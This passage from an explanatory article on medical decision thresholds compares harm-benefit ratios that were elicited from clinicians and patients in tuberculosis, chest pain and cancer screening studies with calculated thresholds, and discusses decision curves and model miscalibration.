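The two lowest figures for Rwanda are almost identical, although one uses the respondents' estimates and the other uses published rates. de Rooij and colleagues conclude that the respondents had a fair idea of the individual harms and that the gap arose when they combined these into a threshold. The South Asian results support this, even though the physicians there misjudged the rates. They thought that treatment kills 0.7% of patients, nearly eight times the published 0.09%, and that it makes 1.5% ill, compared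 with a published 5.8%. These errors partly cancelled out, and they cannot explain why the ratings gave 25%, because the calculated threshold of 2.9% already includes them. For the physicians' own estimates to give 25%, unnecessary treatment would have to be about 14 times as harmful as they thought.

The rating scale may explain part of the South Asian gap. The ratio of two ratings from 1 to 10 cannot exceed 10 to 1, so the threshold cannot fall below 9% unless a physician gives a rating above 10, which the interviewers allowed. Sreeramareddy and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale tends to compress high ratings, and the median of 9 for missed disease suggests that many physicians were near the top of the scale. The Rwandan figure doesn't have this problem because respondents could name any probability, but it comes from only 28 people.

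The ratings and the calculations also gave opposite orders for how worried each country's physicians were about missing the disease. The median ratio from the ratings was 8 to 1 in India, 2 to 1 in Pakistan and 1.4 to 1 in Bangladesh. The ratios calculated from published rates were 12, 19 and 22 to 1, respectively. An investigator therefore could not correct the ratings by multiplying them by a constant.

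### Severity changes the threshold

Vignettes give an even wider range of thresholds, but with good reason, because they describe different patients. In *Determining clinical decision thresholds for HIV-positive patients suspected of having tuberculosis*, Boyles, Locatelli and colleagues (2017) presented six scenarios with randomly varied probabilities of disease and received 165 replies. The patients differed in how stable their condition was and where in the body the infection might be.

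| Patient | Threshold if unstable | Threshold if stable |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Outpatient, possible tuberculosis of the lungs | 29.1% | 74.5% |
| Possible tuberculous meningitis | 0% | 51.4% |

The clinicians were much more willing to treat when a delay could be fatal, as the threshold formula implies they should be. A threshold of 3.4% for an unstable inpatient means that a missed case is 28 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. The threshold of 0% for unstable patients with possible meningitis corresponds to no finite ratio, and probably means that the clinicians would treat at any probability in the vignettes.

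The thresholds for stable patients are harder to believe. A threshold of 79.6% implies that unnecessary treatment is about four times as bad as a missed case, even though untreated tuberculosis is often fatal. The clinicians probably assumed that they could wait, do more tests and treat later if necessary, so the harm of not treating was only the harm of a delay. The calculations for South Asia instead used the harm to patients who never get treatment, which includes a death rate of 55%.

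Disagreement between two studies does not prove that either method is faulty, because respondents asked about "a patient with suspected tuberculosis" may have imagined different patients. In the survey by Boyles and colleagues, changing an inpatient from stable to unstable raised the cost ratio from about 0.3:1 to 28:1.

### Group discussion against individual decisions

Two studies compared methods using the same decision and largely the same people. Jacobs and colleagues had postgraduate students divide 100 points among the harms of both errors, and also gave some classes vignettes. Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues repeated the comparison with 138 doctors, nurses and programme managers in South Africa and Lesotho, 115 of whom did both tasks (*Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique*). The questions covered patients who come to a clinic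 and people whom health workers screen in the community.

| Decision | Group weighing | Cost ratio | Vignettes | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for drug-resistant tuberculosis | 50.9% | 1.0 to 1 | 35.9% | 1.8 to 1 |
| Isolate for possible COVID-19 | 43.3% | 1.3 to 1 | 24.3% | 3.1 to 1 |
| Treat for tuberculosis, clinic | 37.7% | 1.7 to 1 | 27.7% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Treat for tuberculosis, community | 38.2% | 1.6 to 1 | 37.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

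In three of the four comparisons, people were clearly more willing to act on a described patient than their weighing of the harms implied. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the principle "first do no harm" may have more influence in a group discussion, which would give false positives more weight. This explanation doesn't fit all of the evidence from southern Africa, where the two methods gave almost the same threshold for the clinic among doctors, 34.2% and 34.4%. The difference was mainly among other staff, such as nurses, whose threshold was 39.6% by weighing and 24.4% by vignettes. But the students' answers in the pilot also differed between methods, and nearly all of those students had medical degrees.

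The methods still agree much better with each other than with the calculations. The cost ratios in the table are all between 1 and 3.1, whereas calculations from published rates gave 36 to 1 in Rwanda and 16 to 1 in South Asia. Keter and colleagues take their results as evidence that calculations based only on measurable harms are insufficient. Agreement between the two methods does not establish this, because health workers with the same training could make the same mistake.

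Different groups using the same method did not always agree either. Two groups weighed the harms of switching an HIV patient to a second line of drugs. One had a threshold of 24.3%, or 3.1 to 1, and the other 45.6%, or 1.2 to 1. The first had listed four harms of a false positive and seven of a false negative, while the second had listed seven and six. This fits Jacobs and colleagues' suspicion that listing fewer harms lowers their total weight. But two groups weighing treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis listed nine and five harms of a false positive and still had nearly the same thresholds, 50.9% and 50.1%, so the length of the list cannot be the only influence.

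The order in which groups discuss the harms may also affect the threshold. In southern Africa, groups that began with the harms of false positives had an average threshold for community screening of 42.1%, compared with 32.3% for groups that began with false negatives. The uncertainty intervals overlap slightly, and Keter and colleagues report no significant differences between subgroups. Still, the difference of about ten points is as large as the one between methods in the clinic. Facilitators could easily balance any effect of order by having half of the groups begin with each type of harm.

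### Whose probability counts

The largest discrepancy Keter and colleagues found came from whose probability estimates they used in the analysis. They first used a probability of tuberculosis agreed by experts for each vignette, which gave the thresholds of 27.7% and 37.7% in the table. The participants' own estimates were nearly always higher. In one clinic vignette, the experts put the probability at 2% and the participants put it at 47% on average. When Keter and colleagues repeated the analysis with the participants' estimates, the thresholds rose to 62.1% for the clinic and 60.5% for the community.

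Both analyses used the same decisions from the clinic vignettes, but the ratio of the harm of a missed case to the harm of unnecessary treatment fell from 2.6 in the first to 0.6 in the second. One analyst would report that health workers consider a missed case much worse than unnecessary treatment, and the other would report that they consider it less bad. Keter and colleagues cannot tell whether the participants believed their high estimates or raised them to justify treating. If participants raised them, the 62.1% is weak evidence of how they weigh errors.

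Direct questions have the same problem. If a clinician overestimates risks, the threshold they state is too high to use with a calibrated model, even if they weigh the harms perfectly.

Doctors can also make sensible decisions when their probability estimates are wrong. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* (De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues, 2020) presented general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States with vignettes of possible appendicitis and sore throats. Only 29% of the probability estimates for appendicitis and 39% for streptococcal throat infection fell in the correct range. Yet the decisions mostly matched recommendations, with an agreement score of 0.74 for appendicitis and 0.66 for sore throats, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The doctors may have recognised familiar combinations of symptoms without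 calculating a risk.

The thresholds inferred from those decisions can be misleading. The GPs began investigating at a 52% probability of appendicitis but at a 16% probability of streptococcal infection, as if they were less worried about appendicitis, a potentially dangerous disease. De Alencastro and colleagues explain that the probabilities for appendicitis came from hospital studies and were too high for general practice, and that a throat test is cheap and quick. Swiss doctors had a treatment threshold of 100% for streptococcal infection, compared with 61% for American doctors, because they are trained to do a rapid test even when the infection is likely, not because they think antibiotics are infinitely harmful.

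### Asking the same people again

Two groups in the pilot by Jacobs and colleagues weighed the harms twice. One, a group of eight, moved from 60.7% to 51.8% for drug-resistant tuberculosis, so a false positive went from about one and a half times as bad as a miss to about equally bad. The new figure was close to those of the other three groups (50% to 53%), whose results this group had not seen. The HIV group that repeated the weighing moved from 45.6% to 41.5%.

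In the tuberculosis group, the confidence interval, which reflects how much the individual thresholds varied, widened from about 7 to 12 percentage points, so the members did not simply move towards each other. In the HIV group it narrowed from 8 to about 5 points, which either conformity or persuasion would produce. Two small groups cannot settle whether conformity played a part, but they show that a threshold from a single round can differ by several points from the one the same people would give after further thought.

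The participants always said they would accept their group's threshold as policy, even when their individual thresholds varied considerably. Jacobs and colleagues warn that some may have said so to please the facilitators, who were also their teachers.

The influenza study by Cai and colleagues gave more stable results. In it, 202 clinicians decided how to manage each patient before and after learning the result of a home test. The probability above which they would treat at once fell from 62.8% to 59.4% after the result, and the probability above which they would do more than treat symptoms rose from 23.7% to 26.3%. Just over half of the individual decisions changed, but mostly because the test had changed the probability of influenza.

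However, the clinicians answered different questions in the two analyses. The first used their own probability estimates, and the second used calculated probabilities that the researchers had given them. The stable result is also an average over a large group. Among the few clinicians who worked outside primary care, the treatment threshold fell from 53.9% to 37.1%. These figures do not convert directly to cost ratios, because the clinicians had the further option of asking the patient to come in.

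That middle option may explain why the result differs from earlier work. A previous study with the same method found that American doctors started testing for influenza at a probability of 5%, compared with about 24% in this study. The middle option in the earlier study was a rapid test, while here it was a visit to the surgery, which is more trouble for everyone. The thresholds could therefore differ even if doctors in both studies gave a missed case the same weight.

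### Do physicians follow any threshold model?

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether a calculated threshold or one that includes regret better predicts decisions. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, three vignettes about pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and three about acute myeloid leukaemia. For each disease, the treatment's ratio of benefit to harm was intermediate in one vignette, higher in another and lower in the third.

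The researchers compared three models. The first calculates the threshold from published benefits and harms. The second uses each physician's ratings of how much they would regret failing to treat and treating unnecessarily. The third, called dual-processing, combines fast, emotional judgement with slower calculation. It starts from the first model's threshold, then raises it for physicians who would regret unnecessary treatment more and lowers it for those who would regret failing to treat more.

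| Share who would treat | High benefit relative to harm | Intermediate | Low benefit relative to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 100% | 98% | 39% |
| Leukaemia | 88% | 66% | 20% |

Physicians were less willing to treat when the treatment offered less benefit for its harm, as every threshold model predicts, and their regret ratings changed in the same direction. For embolism, the median ratio of regret for omitting necessary treatment to regret for giving unnecessary treatment fell from 5.3 to 3.2 to about 1, which corresponds to thresholds of 16%, 24% and 51%.

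Across the six vignettes combined, the calculated threshold agreed with 68% of individual decisions, the regret threshold with 76% and the dual-processing threshold with 85%. Djulbegovic and colleagues report odds ratios of 1.75 for dual-processing against calculation and 2.61 for dual-processing against regret. These two figures seem to have been swapped in print, since each lies in the middle of the other's confidence interval. Swapping them back gives dual-processing a larger advantage over calculation than over regret, which is consistent with the percentages.

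The reported counts imply that the calculated threshold favoured treatment in all six vignettes, so the physicians withheld treatment in all 78 decisions that departed from it. They behaved as if their thresholds were higher than the calculated ones, as the health workers in Rwanda and South Asia did.

Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this was not a mistake in arithmetic. Someone who multiplies two large numbers wrongly will accept a calculator's answer, but the researchers had told these physicians when treatment was justified, and the physicians still decided otherwise. One weakness of this argument is that the explicit advice came before the intermediate vignettes, which produced only 15 of the 78 departures. Another 58 came from the vignettes with a low ratio of benefit to harm, where physicians may not have worked out what the advice implied.

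The better fit of the regret models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they use each physician's own ratings for the particular patient, while the calculated model uses the same threshold for everyone. A physician who has already decided not to treat could easily adjust the ratings to match. The experiment shows that regret ratings help to predict decisions, but not that regret ought to determine the threshold.

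### Why are the calculated thresholds so much lower?

Regret does not seem to explain the gap in tuberculosis, because adding it to the calculation does not bring the calculated threshold close to the stated one. In Rwanda, adding regret and cost together raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%. Some of that rise must be due to cost, since the clinicians' median estimate of the price of treatment was $300. In South Asia, adding regret lowered the threshold from 2.9% to 2.0%, further from the 25% that the ratings gave.

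A related explanation is that people judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow, but two surveys of physicians don't support it. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that tuberculosis clinicians do this, because they regretted a death from unjustified treatment more than a death from justified treatment. But the doctor caused both deaths, so the relevant comparison is with a death from lack of treatment, which the South Asian physicians regretted most. Counting a natural death as 1, they gave a median weight of 4 to a death from lack of treatment, 3 to a death from unjustified treatment and 1 to a death from justified treatment. In an earlier survey by Moreira and colleagues in Nepal, Ecuador, Laos and Rwanda, physicians rated the harm of failing to treat at 10 and of unnecessary treatment at 4.5.

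The calculation leaves out harms such as stigma, lost income and the chance that doctors stop looking for the patient's actual disease. Including them could raise the threshold to 25%, but only if they were very large. With published rates, the South Asian calculation equates the harm of leaving 100 tuberculosis patients untreated with 59 deaths, and the harm of treating 100 healthy people with 3.5. For a 25% threshold, the second figure would have to be almost 20, so the omitted harms would have to be as bad as 16 deaths for every 100 people treated unnecessarily. A missed cancer or heart disease could be that serious for some patients, but stigma and lost income are unlikely to add up to so much.

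The assumption that an untreated patient stays untreated makes a bigger difference. Suppose that most patients sent home come back and get treatment in time, so that waiting causes only a tenth of the harm of never treating. The benefit of immediate treatment falls from 59 to 5.9, the harm stays at 3.5 and the threshold becomes 3.5/(3.5 + 5.9), or 37%. The one-tenth is invented, so the close match with the 37.7% from group weighing in southern Africa is a coincidence, but the example shows that one realistic change to the model can close most of the gap. The chance to treat later would also explain why thresholds for stable patients are so high.

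The calculation also compares the outcome for an untreated patient to perfect health, which is the mistake the surgeon made in the ovarian cancer example. Correcting it would raise the threshold only from about 6% to between 6% and 7%, because treatment succeeds in about 90% of new patients in the three countries.

Whether the people or the model is wrong therefore depends on what happens to patients who go untreated. Take 100 people who each have a 50% risk of tuberculosis. Someone with a threshold of 52.5% would treat none of them. If the 50 who have the disease never get treatment, the harm is equivalent to about 30 deaths, whereas the drugs would have caused harm equivalent to about 3.5 deaths. It is hard to believe that a clinician who saw these numbers would still treat no one. But if the clinic can see all 100 again within a week, waiting is reasonable, and the calculated threshold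 of under 3% is the misleading one.

Both kinds of error are probably present. People react to severity, benefit and harm in the right direction, so their answers contain information about their preferences. But their thresholds also depend on the scale, the order of discussion and their inflated sense of the risk, none of which should affect how bad a miss is. The most direct way to separate mistakes from considered disagreement with the model would be to show respondents the consequences of their stated thresholds, specify whether the patient would return, and then ask again. The tuberculosis studies did not do this.

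### An acceptable miss rate is not a cost ratio

When assessing chest pain, doctors were more cautious about missing a case than a calculation of harms and benefits would support, whereas in tuberculosis they were less cautious. The concern in chest pain is a heart attack or a similar emergency caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. *An international, stepped wedge, cluster-randomized trial investigating the 0/1-h algorithm* (Inoue, Tan and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which emergency physicians would tolerate missing fewer than 1% of serious cardiac events. It also cites an analysis by Kline and colleagues, who calculated that a rate of about 2% could be acceptable, because below this risk further testing does more harm than good. A general tendency to overstate small probabilities cannot explain the results for both diseases. Fear of lawsuits might contribute in chest pain, since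 a doctor is more likely to be blamed for a missed heart attack than for an unnecessary test.

The 1% and 2% figures also measure different things. Kline's 2% is the risk at which testing and not testing are equally good for an individual patient, which means that one missed case is as bad as 49 unnecessary rounds of testing. The 1% is a miss rate across a whole group of patients, most of whom have risks well below the threshold, and it does not count false positives.

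In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have an acute coronary syndrome. One rule refers 400 patients and finds 45 of the cases, so it misses 5 among the 600 sent home (0.8%). A more cautious rule refers 700 and finds 48, so it misses 2 among the 300 sent home (0.7%). Both rules meet a 1% limit on misses. The cautious rule finds three more cases but causes 297 more unnecessary referrals, or 99 for each extra case. It is better only for someone with a threshold below 1%, and someone who accepts Kline's 2% should prefer the first rule. Both people could set the same 1% limit on misses, so the limit doesn't show which rule a person should prefer.

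A miss rate also changes with prevalence. If only 9 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, a doctor could send everyone home without exceeding the limit. The phrase "1% miss rate" is ambiguous too, since it may mean 1% of the patients sent home or 1% of the patients who have the disease. Under the first rule in the example, 0.8% of the patients sent home have the disease, but they make up 10% of all cases.

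Asking about both errors helps only if the questions make people trade one against the other. *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* (Harskamp, van Peet and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 313 Dutch GPs about patients without typical symptoms. About 70% would accept a 0.1% to 1% risk of missing the condition. For each true case, 75% would accept at most 50 unnecessary referrals, and the most common answer was 10 to 25.

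The two answers conflict if we read each as a threshold. A limit of 1% on the risk of a miss implies 99 unnecessary referrals per case, while a limit of 10 to 25 referrals implies a threshold of between about 4% and 9%. Harskamp and colleagues point out that clinical judgement alone cannot satisfy both limits. GPs would have to refer almost everyone to keep misses below 1%, and they would miss 1% to 5% if they accepted no more than 25 to 50 unnecessary referrals per case. The GPs were describing the performance they would like from a better test. To learn their harm-benefit ratio, an interviewer would have to ask how many additional referrals they would accept to avoid one more miss.

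## Do patients and clinicians weigh errors alike?

Almost all the thresholds and limits described so far came from health workers, who recommend treatments and tests but do not undergo them. Vickers and colleagues (2016) accept relying on health workers to set a study's range of thresholds, which they expect to cover patients' preferences too, but they want patients to help decide about their own care. Wynants and colleagues write that physicians' judgements tend to differ from patients' views, "which ultimately matter more".

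The two papers disagree less than these statements suggest, and Ben Van Calster and Ewout Steyerberg co-wrote both. The remark about patients concerns a later stage, when health economists look for the best single threshold for a model that has already passed validation. For validation, Wynants and colleagues also consider a broad range of thresholds sufficient. The question is then whether the range clinicians choose includes patients' thresholds, and whether the same strategy is best for both groups.

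### Bowel screening in London

Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked how many additional false positives people would accept to find one more true case, a question not included in the survey of Dutch GPs. They recruited 75 patients over 55 attending a London hospital for scans unrelated to cancer, and 50 doctors, nurses and radiographers who worked with bowel imaging.

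In this choice experiment, participants repeatedly chose between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an "enhanced" scan that found more disease but gave more false positives. Each false positive led to an unnecessary colonoscopy, and the researchers explained that about 1 in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel. In the questions about cancer, the enhanced scan had a sensitivity of 95% instead of 85%, so it found one more cancer per 5,000 people. Its specificity fell in steps from 95% to 10%. Separate questions covered polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. The researchers assumed that a quarter of people have them.

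Three patients did not understand the task, which left 72. The median patient accepted 4,250 more false positives for one more cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. For polyps, Boone and colleagues report 22 for patients and 6 for professionals. These two figures seem too high because the researchers applied the fall in specificity to all 5,000 people, although only the 3,750 without polyps can have a false positive. The table uses corrected figures.

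| One more detected | Patients' cost ratio | Threshold | Professionals' cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4,250 to 1 | 0.02% | 1,250 to 1 | 0.08% |
| Polyp | 16.5 to 1 | 5.7% | 4.5 to 1 | 18% |

The patients' ratios are about three and a half times the professionals' for both conditions. The figure of 4,250 was the highest the researchers offered, so it partly reflects their choice of upper limit. In the cancer questions, 38% of patients chose the enhanced scan however many false positives it caused, compared with 6% of professionals.

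These patients probably had not all thought through what they were accepting. If 1 in 500 colonoscopies perforates the bowel, accepting 4,250 unnecessary colonoscopies to find one more cancer means accepting eight or nine perforations. The researchers showed more slides about the harms to participants who accepted even the lowest specificity, and 16 of the 47 who had refused to trade in the cancer questions then changed their minds.

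All of the patients were over 55, while 49 of the 50 professionals were younger, and the professionals had more education and higher incomes. Among the patients, those who refused to trade were older and less educated than the rest, so age and schooling may explain some of the gap between the groups. But misunderstanding of specificity cannot explain all of it. When asked what they would pay for better cancer detection with no additional false positives, patients gave a median of £201–500 and professionals £101–200, despite the patients' lower incomes.

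### Five hundred false positives per life, not per cancer

Boone and colleagues compare their results with a mammography study in which, they write, women would accept 500 false positives to avoid one missed cancer. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014) give the same figure in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, and three of them had also worked on the bowel study.

The figure comes from *US women's attitudes to false positive mammography results* (Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, 2000) and is a number of false positives per life saved. In this postal survey of 479 women with no history of breast cancer, 63% considered 500 or more false positives per life saved reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. The 500 is therefore one point on the scale that most of the women reached or passed, rather than an average exchange rate.

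Confusing lives saved with cancers detected can change the threshold a great deal, as with the question about "saving" tuberculosis patients. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten detected cancers leads to a life saved. Accepting 500 false positives per life saved is then equivalent to accepting 50 per detected cancer, which gives a threshold of about 2%. Mistaking the 500 for a number per detected cancer would give a threshold of about 0.2%.

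Even the correct figure is hard to interpret as a ratio of harms. In the same survey, 92% of the women believed that mammography could not harm a woman without breast cancer, and 62% did not want to consider false positives when deciding about screening. For someone who sees no harm in a false positive, H is zero and the ratio has no limit, so any number she gives is arbitrary. False positives do harm some women, however. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes two European studies in which women were still worse off psychologically three years after a false positive than women with normal results, although an American study found that the anxiety had gone within a year.

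Other surveys give much lower numbers, mainly because their questions used lower numbers. The same review cites a survey of 1,018 European women in which over 60% would accept a 20% false positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, or about 7 false positives per cancer. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening*, a Canadian review, cites interviews in which a ratio of 25 false positives per death prevented did not change women's willingness to be screened. These results are compatible with those of Schwartz and colleagues, because all of them are numbers that women accepted, not the most they would accept.

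A choice experiment can estimate the limit itself. Hall, Spencer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening*, asked 250 women in England and Wales to choose a hypothetical screening test or no screening. To avoid one death from ovarian cancer, the women would accept 205 more false positives or 2.59 more false negatives. Dividing 205 by 2.59 gives about 79 false positives per missed cancer, which would be a threshold of about 1.2%.

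But the tests listed deaths separately, so the 79 covers only the other harms of a missed cancer, such as false reassurance. If half of all missed cancers led to an additional death, the full ratio would be 79 plus half of 205, or about 180 to 1, and the threshold would be about 0.5%. An analyst who used the published 79 as the full ratio would leave out deaths, the harm that mattered most to these women.

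### American physicians and the public

The gap between patients and professionals can also go the other way. Heidenreich, Finney Rutten and colleagues (2022), in *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk*, surveyed 1,249 members of the US public and 400 physicians, half of them gastroenterologists. Participants chose between bowel cancer tests that differed in type, frequency, sensitivity and specificity. Specificity accounted for 32.8% of the importance of all features for the public and 9.1% for physicians.

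Physicians also had to consider how well each test found precancerous growths, which left less of the total importance for the other attributes. Comparing specificity with sensitivity within each group avoids this problem. Sensitivity ranged from 60% to 100% and specificity from 70% to 100%, so dividing each attribute's importance score by the width of its range gives a rough value per percentage point. The table shows how many points of specificity each group would give up for one more point of sensitivity.

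| Study | Patients or public | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and colleagues, cancer | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Boone and colleagues, polyps | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Heidenreich and colleagues, cancer | 1.3 | 3.5 |

The two studies report fairly similar figures for cancer from clinicians, but their figures from patients and the public differ more than sixfold. One likely reason is that the researchers presented the numbers differently. Heidenreich and colleagues described errors as so many out of 10 people with cancer and so many out of 10 without it. This makes a miss and a false alarm look equally common, although people without cancer far outnumber those with it. Boone and colleagues showed the numbers of additional true and false positives among 5,000 people.

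The American physicians' answers may reflect their preference for colonoscopy more than their view of errors. The statistical model predicted that 96.8% of them would choose colonoscopy over the other tests, compared with 32.5% of the public. A physician who would give everyone a colonoscopy anyway has little reason to mind a false positive that leads to one.

Two studies are too few to establish which group is usually more tolerant of false positives, and few others have compared the two groups. *Stated Preference for Cancer Screening* (Mansfield, Tangka and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 22 studies of what people want from cancer screening, and only three compared the public with clinicians.

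### Is a range enough?

A range can include both groups' thresholds without settling which strategy to use, as the polyp results show. The patients' 5.7% and the professionals' 18% both lie within the 5% to 20% that Vickers and colleagues used for prostate biopsy. Suppose 250 of 1,000 people have polyps, and a programme can either give everyone the standard scan (sensitivity 80%, specificity 85%) or send everyone straight to colonoscopy. The scan would miss 50 people with polyps and spare about 638 people without them a colonoscopy. Assuming that colonoscopy finds every polyp, skipping the scan therefore leads to about 13 unnecessary colonoscopies for each additional person found to have polyps.

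The median patient would accept 16.5 and should prefer colonoscopy for everyone, while the median professional would accept 4.5 and should prefer the scan. The decision curves for the two strategies cross at a threshold of about 7%. In this case, reporting only the range of thresholds would still leave open whose threshold counts.

For cancer, the elicited thresholds lie far below the ranges that most studies plot, and well below the 1% that Wynants and colleagues suggest for a very cautious person deciding on ovarian surgery. Among 10,000 people, 20 of whom have bowel cancer, the standard scan misses 3 cancers and correctly clears 9,481 people. Colonoscopy for everyone would mean about 3,160 unnecessary procedures for each additional cancer found. The median patient would accept this and the median professional would not, a disagreement that a decision curve starting at 1% would not show.

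The same can happen with a prediction model. The hypothetical prostate model in the 2016 paper is slightly miscalibrated, and at very low thresholds, below the urologist's minimum of 5%, it does worse than biopsying every man. If some patients would want a biopsy at a risk of 1%, the model may be the wrong choice for them, and a curve that starts at 5% would not show this.

Analysts can extend a curve to lower thresholds without collecting new preferences, but they may not have enough data. At a threshold of 0.02%, they have to know whether a group's risk is above or below about 1 in 4,000, and a validation study of 4,000 people at that risk would include only about one case on average. They should also check whether respondents hold such an extreme threshold. Boone and colleagues could have asked their patients whether they would want a colonoscopy after a clear scan, when about 1 in 3,160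 people still has cancer. Anyone who said no would contradict a ratio of 4,250 to 1.

Some recent studies of specific models still rely on clinicians alone. In *Update of a prediction model for postoperative shoulder stiffness* (2025), four surgeons chose thresholds of 10%, 15% and 25% for offering more intensive rehabilitation, knowing that about 10% of patients develop stiffness. A false positive mostly means unneeded physiotherapy. A patient who would accept the extra rehabilitation at a 5% risk of stiffness has a threshold below all three, and might do better if everyone received it. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (2026) compares four ways of setting a threshold for preventing blood clots in hospital patients. The researchers surveyed physicians but used only medical records from patients.

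Clinical threshold ranges can also differ. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram integrating MRI findings* evaluates a prostate biopsy model at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, whereas the urologist's range in the 2016 paper ended at 20%. Raising the cut-off from 25% to 30% avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 more significant cancers, so it spared only 15 men an unnecessary biopsy, or 2.5 per additional missed cancer. Anyone with the urologist's own threshold of 10% would want at least nine men spared per missed cancer, and so would prefer the 25% cut-off to the 30% one.

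### When the person asked does not bear the harm

Boone and colleagues' main arguments for each side are that clinicians request the tests and understand their consequences best, while patients undergo the tests and society pays for them. But patients and society may want different things. The researchers asked participants to think of their own odds, as in roulette. At the lowest specificity, the enhanced scan added about an 85% chance of an unnecessary colonoscopy for a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a cancer that the standard scan would miss. A patient who accepts this bears the discomfort and the risk of perforation, but not the price of the procedure or the delay for others on the waiting list. If professionals considered the price and the delay, their lower ratio need not mean that they cared less about missed cancers.

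Clinicians have reasons to prefer either a low or a high threshold. A doctor may fear blame for a missed cancer and does not feel the pain of an unnecessary colonoscopy, which favours a low threshold. But a doctor whose clinic is full also bears part of the burden of false positives, which favours a higher one. When the developer of an AI safety classifier sets a threshold and other people bear most of the harm from errors, the developer's preference is no easier to predict. An interviewer should therefore specify whose harms count and whether the respondent is choosing for themselves or for everyone the policy affects.

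People who have experienced a harm are not necessarily less tolerant of it. A survey by Schwartz and colleagues included 76 women who had had a false positive mammogram followed by a biopsy. Of these women, 71% would accept 500 or more false positives per life saved, compared with 63% of all respondents, and 39% would accept 10,000 or more, compared with 37%.

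## What does a single harm-benefit ratio leave out?

Even when patients and clinicians agree on a threshold, net benefit describes a simplified version of their decision. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016) explain in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* that the formula assumes every patient with the disease gains the same benefit from treatment, every patient without it bears the same harm, and neither amount depends on the predicted risk. The formula is also valid only if the threshold matches those benefits and harms.

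An analyst needs only predicted risks and outcomes to draw a decision curve. These contain no information about the benefits and harms of treatment, so the curve cannot show whether a threshold reflects them. Kerr and colleagues therefore warn against using the curve to find the best threshold. Some authors are tempted to pick the threshold with the highest net benefit, which leads to low thresholds because most curves slope downwards. Others pick the region where the model is furthest above the default strategies, which tends to lead to high thresholds. The threshold has to be chosen first, and the curve then shows how well each strategy does for someone with that threshold.

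### Predictions that are too high or too low

Miscalibration changes the true risk at which a doctor acts. Kerr and colleagues consider a treatment threshold of 6% and a model that predicts twice each patient's true risk. A doctor who treats at a predicted risk of 6% is then treating at a true risk of 3%, as if a missed case were 32 times as bad as a false alarm instead of 16 times.

Treating 1,000 patients who each have a true risk of 4% helps 40 people and leads to 960 unnecessary treatments. At the intended threshold of 6%, this changes the total net benefit by 40 − 960 × 6/94, or about −21 true positives. A model that halves every risk leads to undertreatment, because the doctor doesn't treat until the true risk reaches 12%. Leaving 1,000 patients with a true risk of 10% untreated loses 100 − 900 × 6/94, or about 43 true positives.

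This is a weakness of the model rather than of net benefit, which correctly describes what happens when doctors use the predictions as they stand. Hoessly shows where the damage appears on the curve by rewriting the formula:

Net benefit = share of patients flagged × (event rate among them − pt) / (1 − pt)

A model that overestimates risk flags healthier patients, which can make it worse than treating no one, especially at thresholds above the prevalence. A model that underestimates risk leaves too many cases unflagged and may do worse than treating everyone, mostly at thresholds below the prevalence. The Framingham model, which did poorly in Britain, is an example of overestimation. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) cites an evaluation in which it overestimated risk for both men and women and did harm at thresholds of about 20% and above.

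A model can beat both default strategies and still be badly calibrated. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that investigators should consider recalibrating whenever this could meaningfully improve net benefit, not only when the model does worse than a default. Comparisons between models are less sensitive to miscalibration. In *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*, poor calibration in some groups of patients lowered each model's net benefit but hardly changed the differences between models that were miscalibrated in similar ways.

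Recalibration requires outcome data from the place where doctors will use the model, and a hospital that has just adopted it has none. Rothblum and Yona show how to choose a threshold knowing only the maximum amount by which the predictions could be off in either direction. They choose the one that minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most a threshold could lose compared with the best threshold in hindsight.

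Take an intended threshold of 5% and predictions that may be wrong by up to 8 percentage points. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% could have a true risk of anything from 0% to 12%. Not treating could be a mistake by as much as 7 points (12 − 5), while treating could be a mistake by at most 5 (5 − 0), so the cautious choice is to treat. At a predicted 2%, the true risk is at most 10% and the two possible mistakes are equal. The adjusted threshold is therefore 2%. In general, with a maximum error of α, it is:

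- 0 if pt is below α/2, so that everyone gets treatment
- 2pt − α if pt is between α/2 and α
- pt itself if it is between α and 1 − α, with mirror-image rules above that

The threshold moves only near the ends of the scale. A prediction of 4% can be at most 4 points too high, because risk cannot be below zero, but it can be too low by much more. If the possible error were 3 points instead of 8, the 5% threshold would not move.

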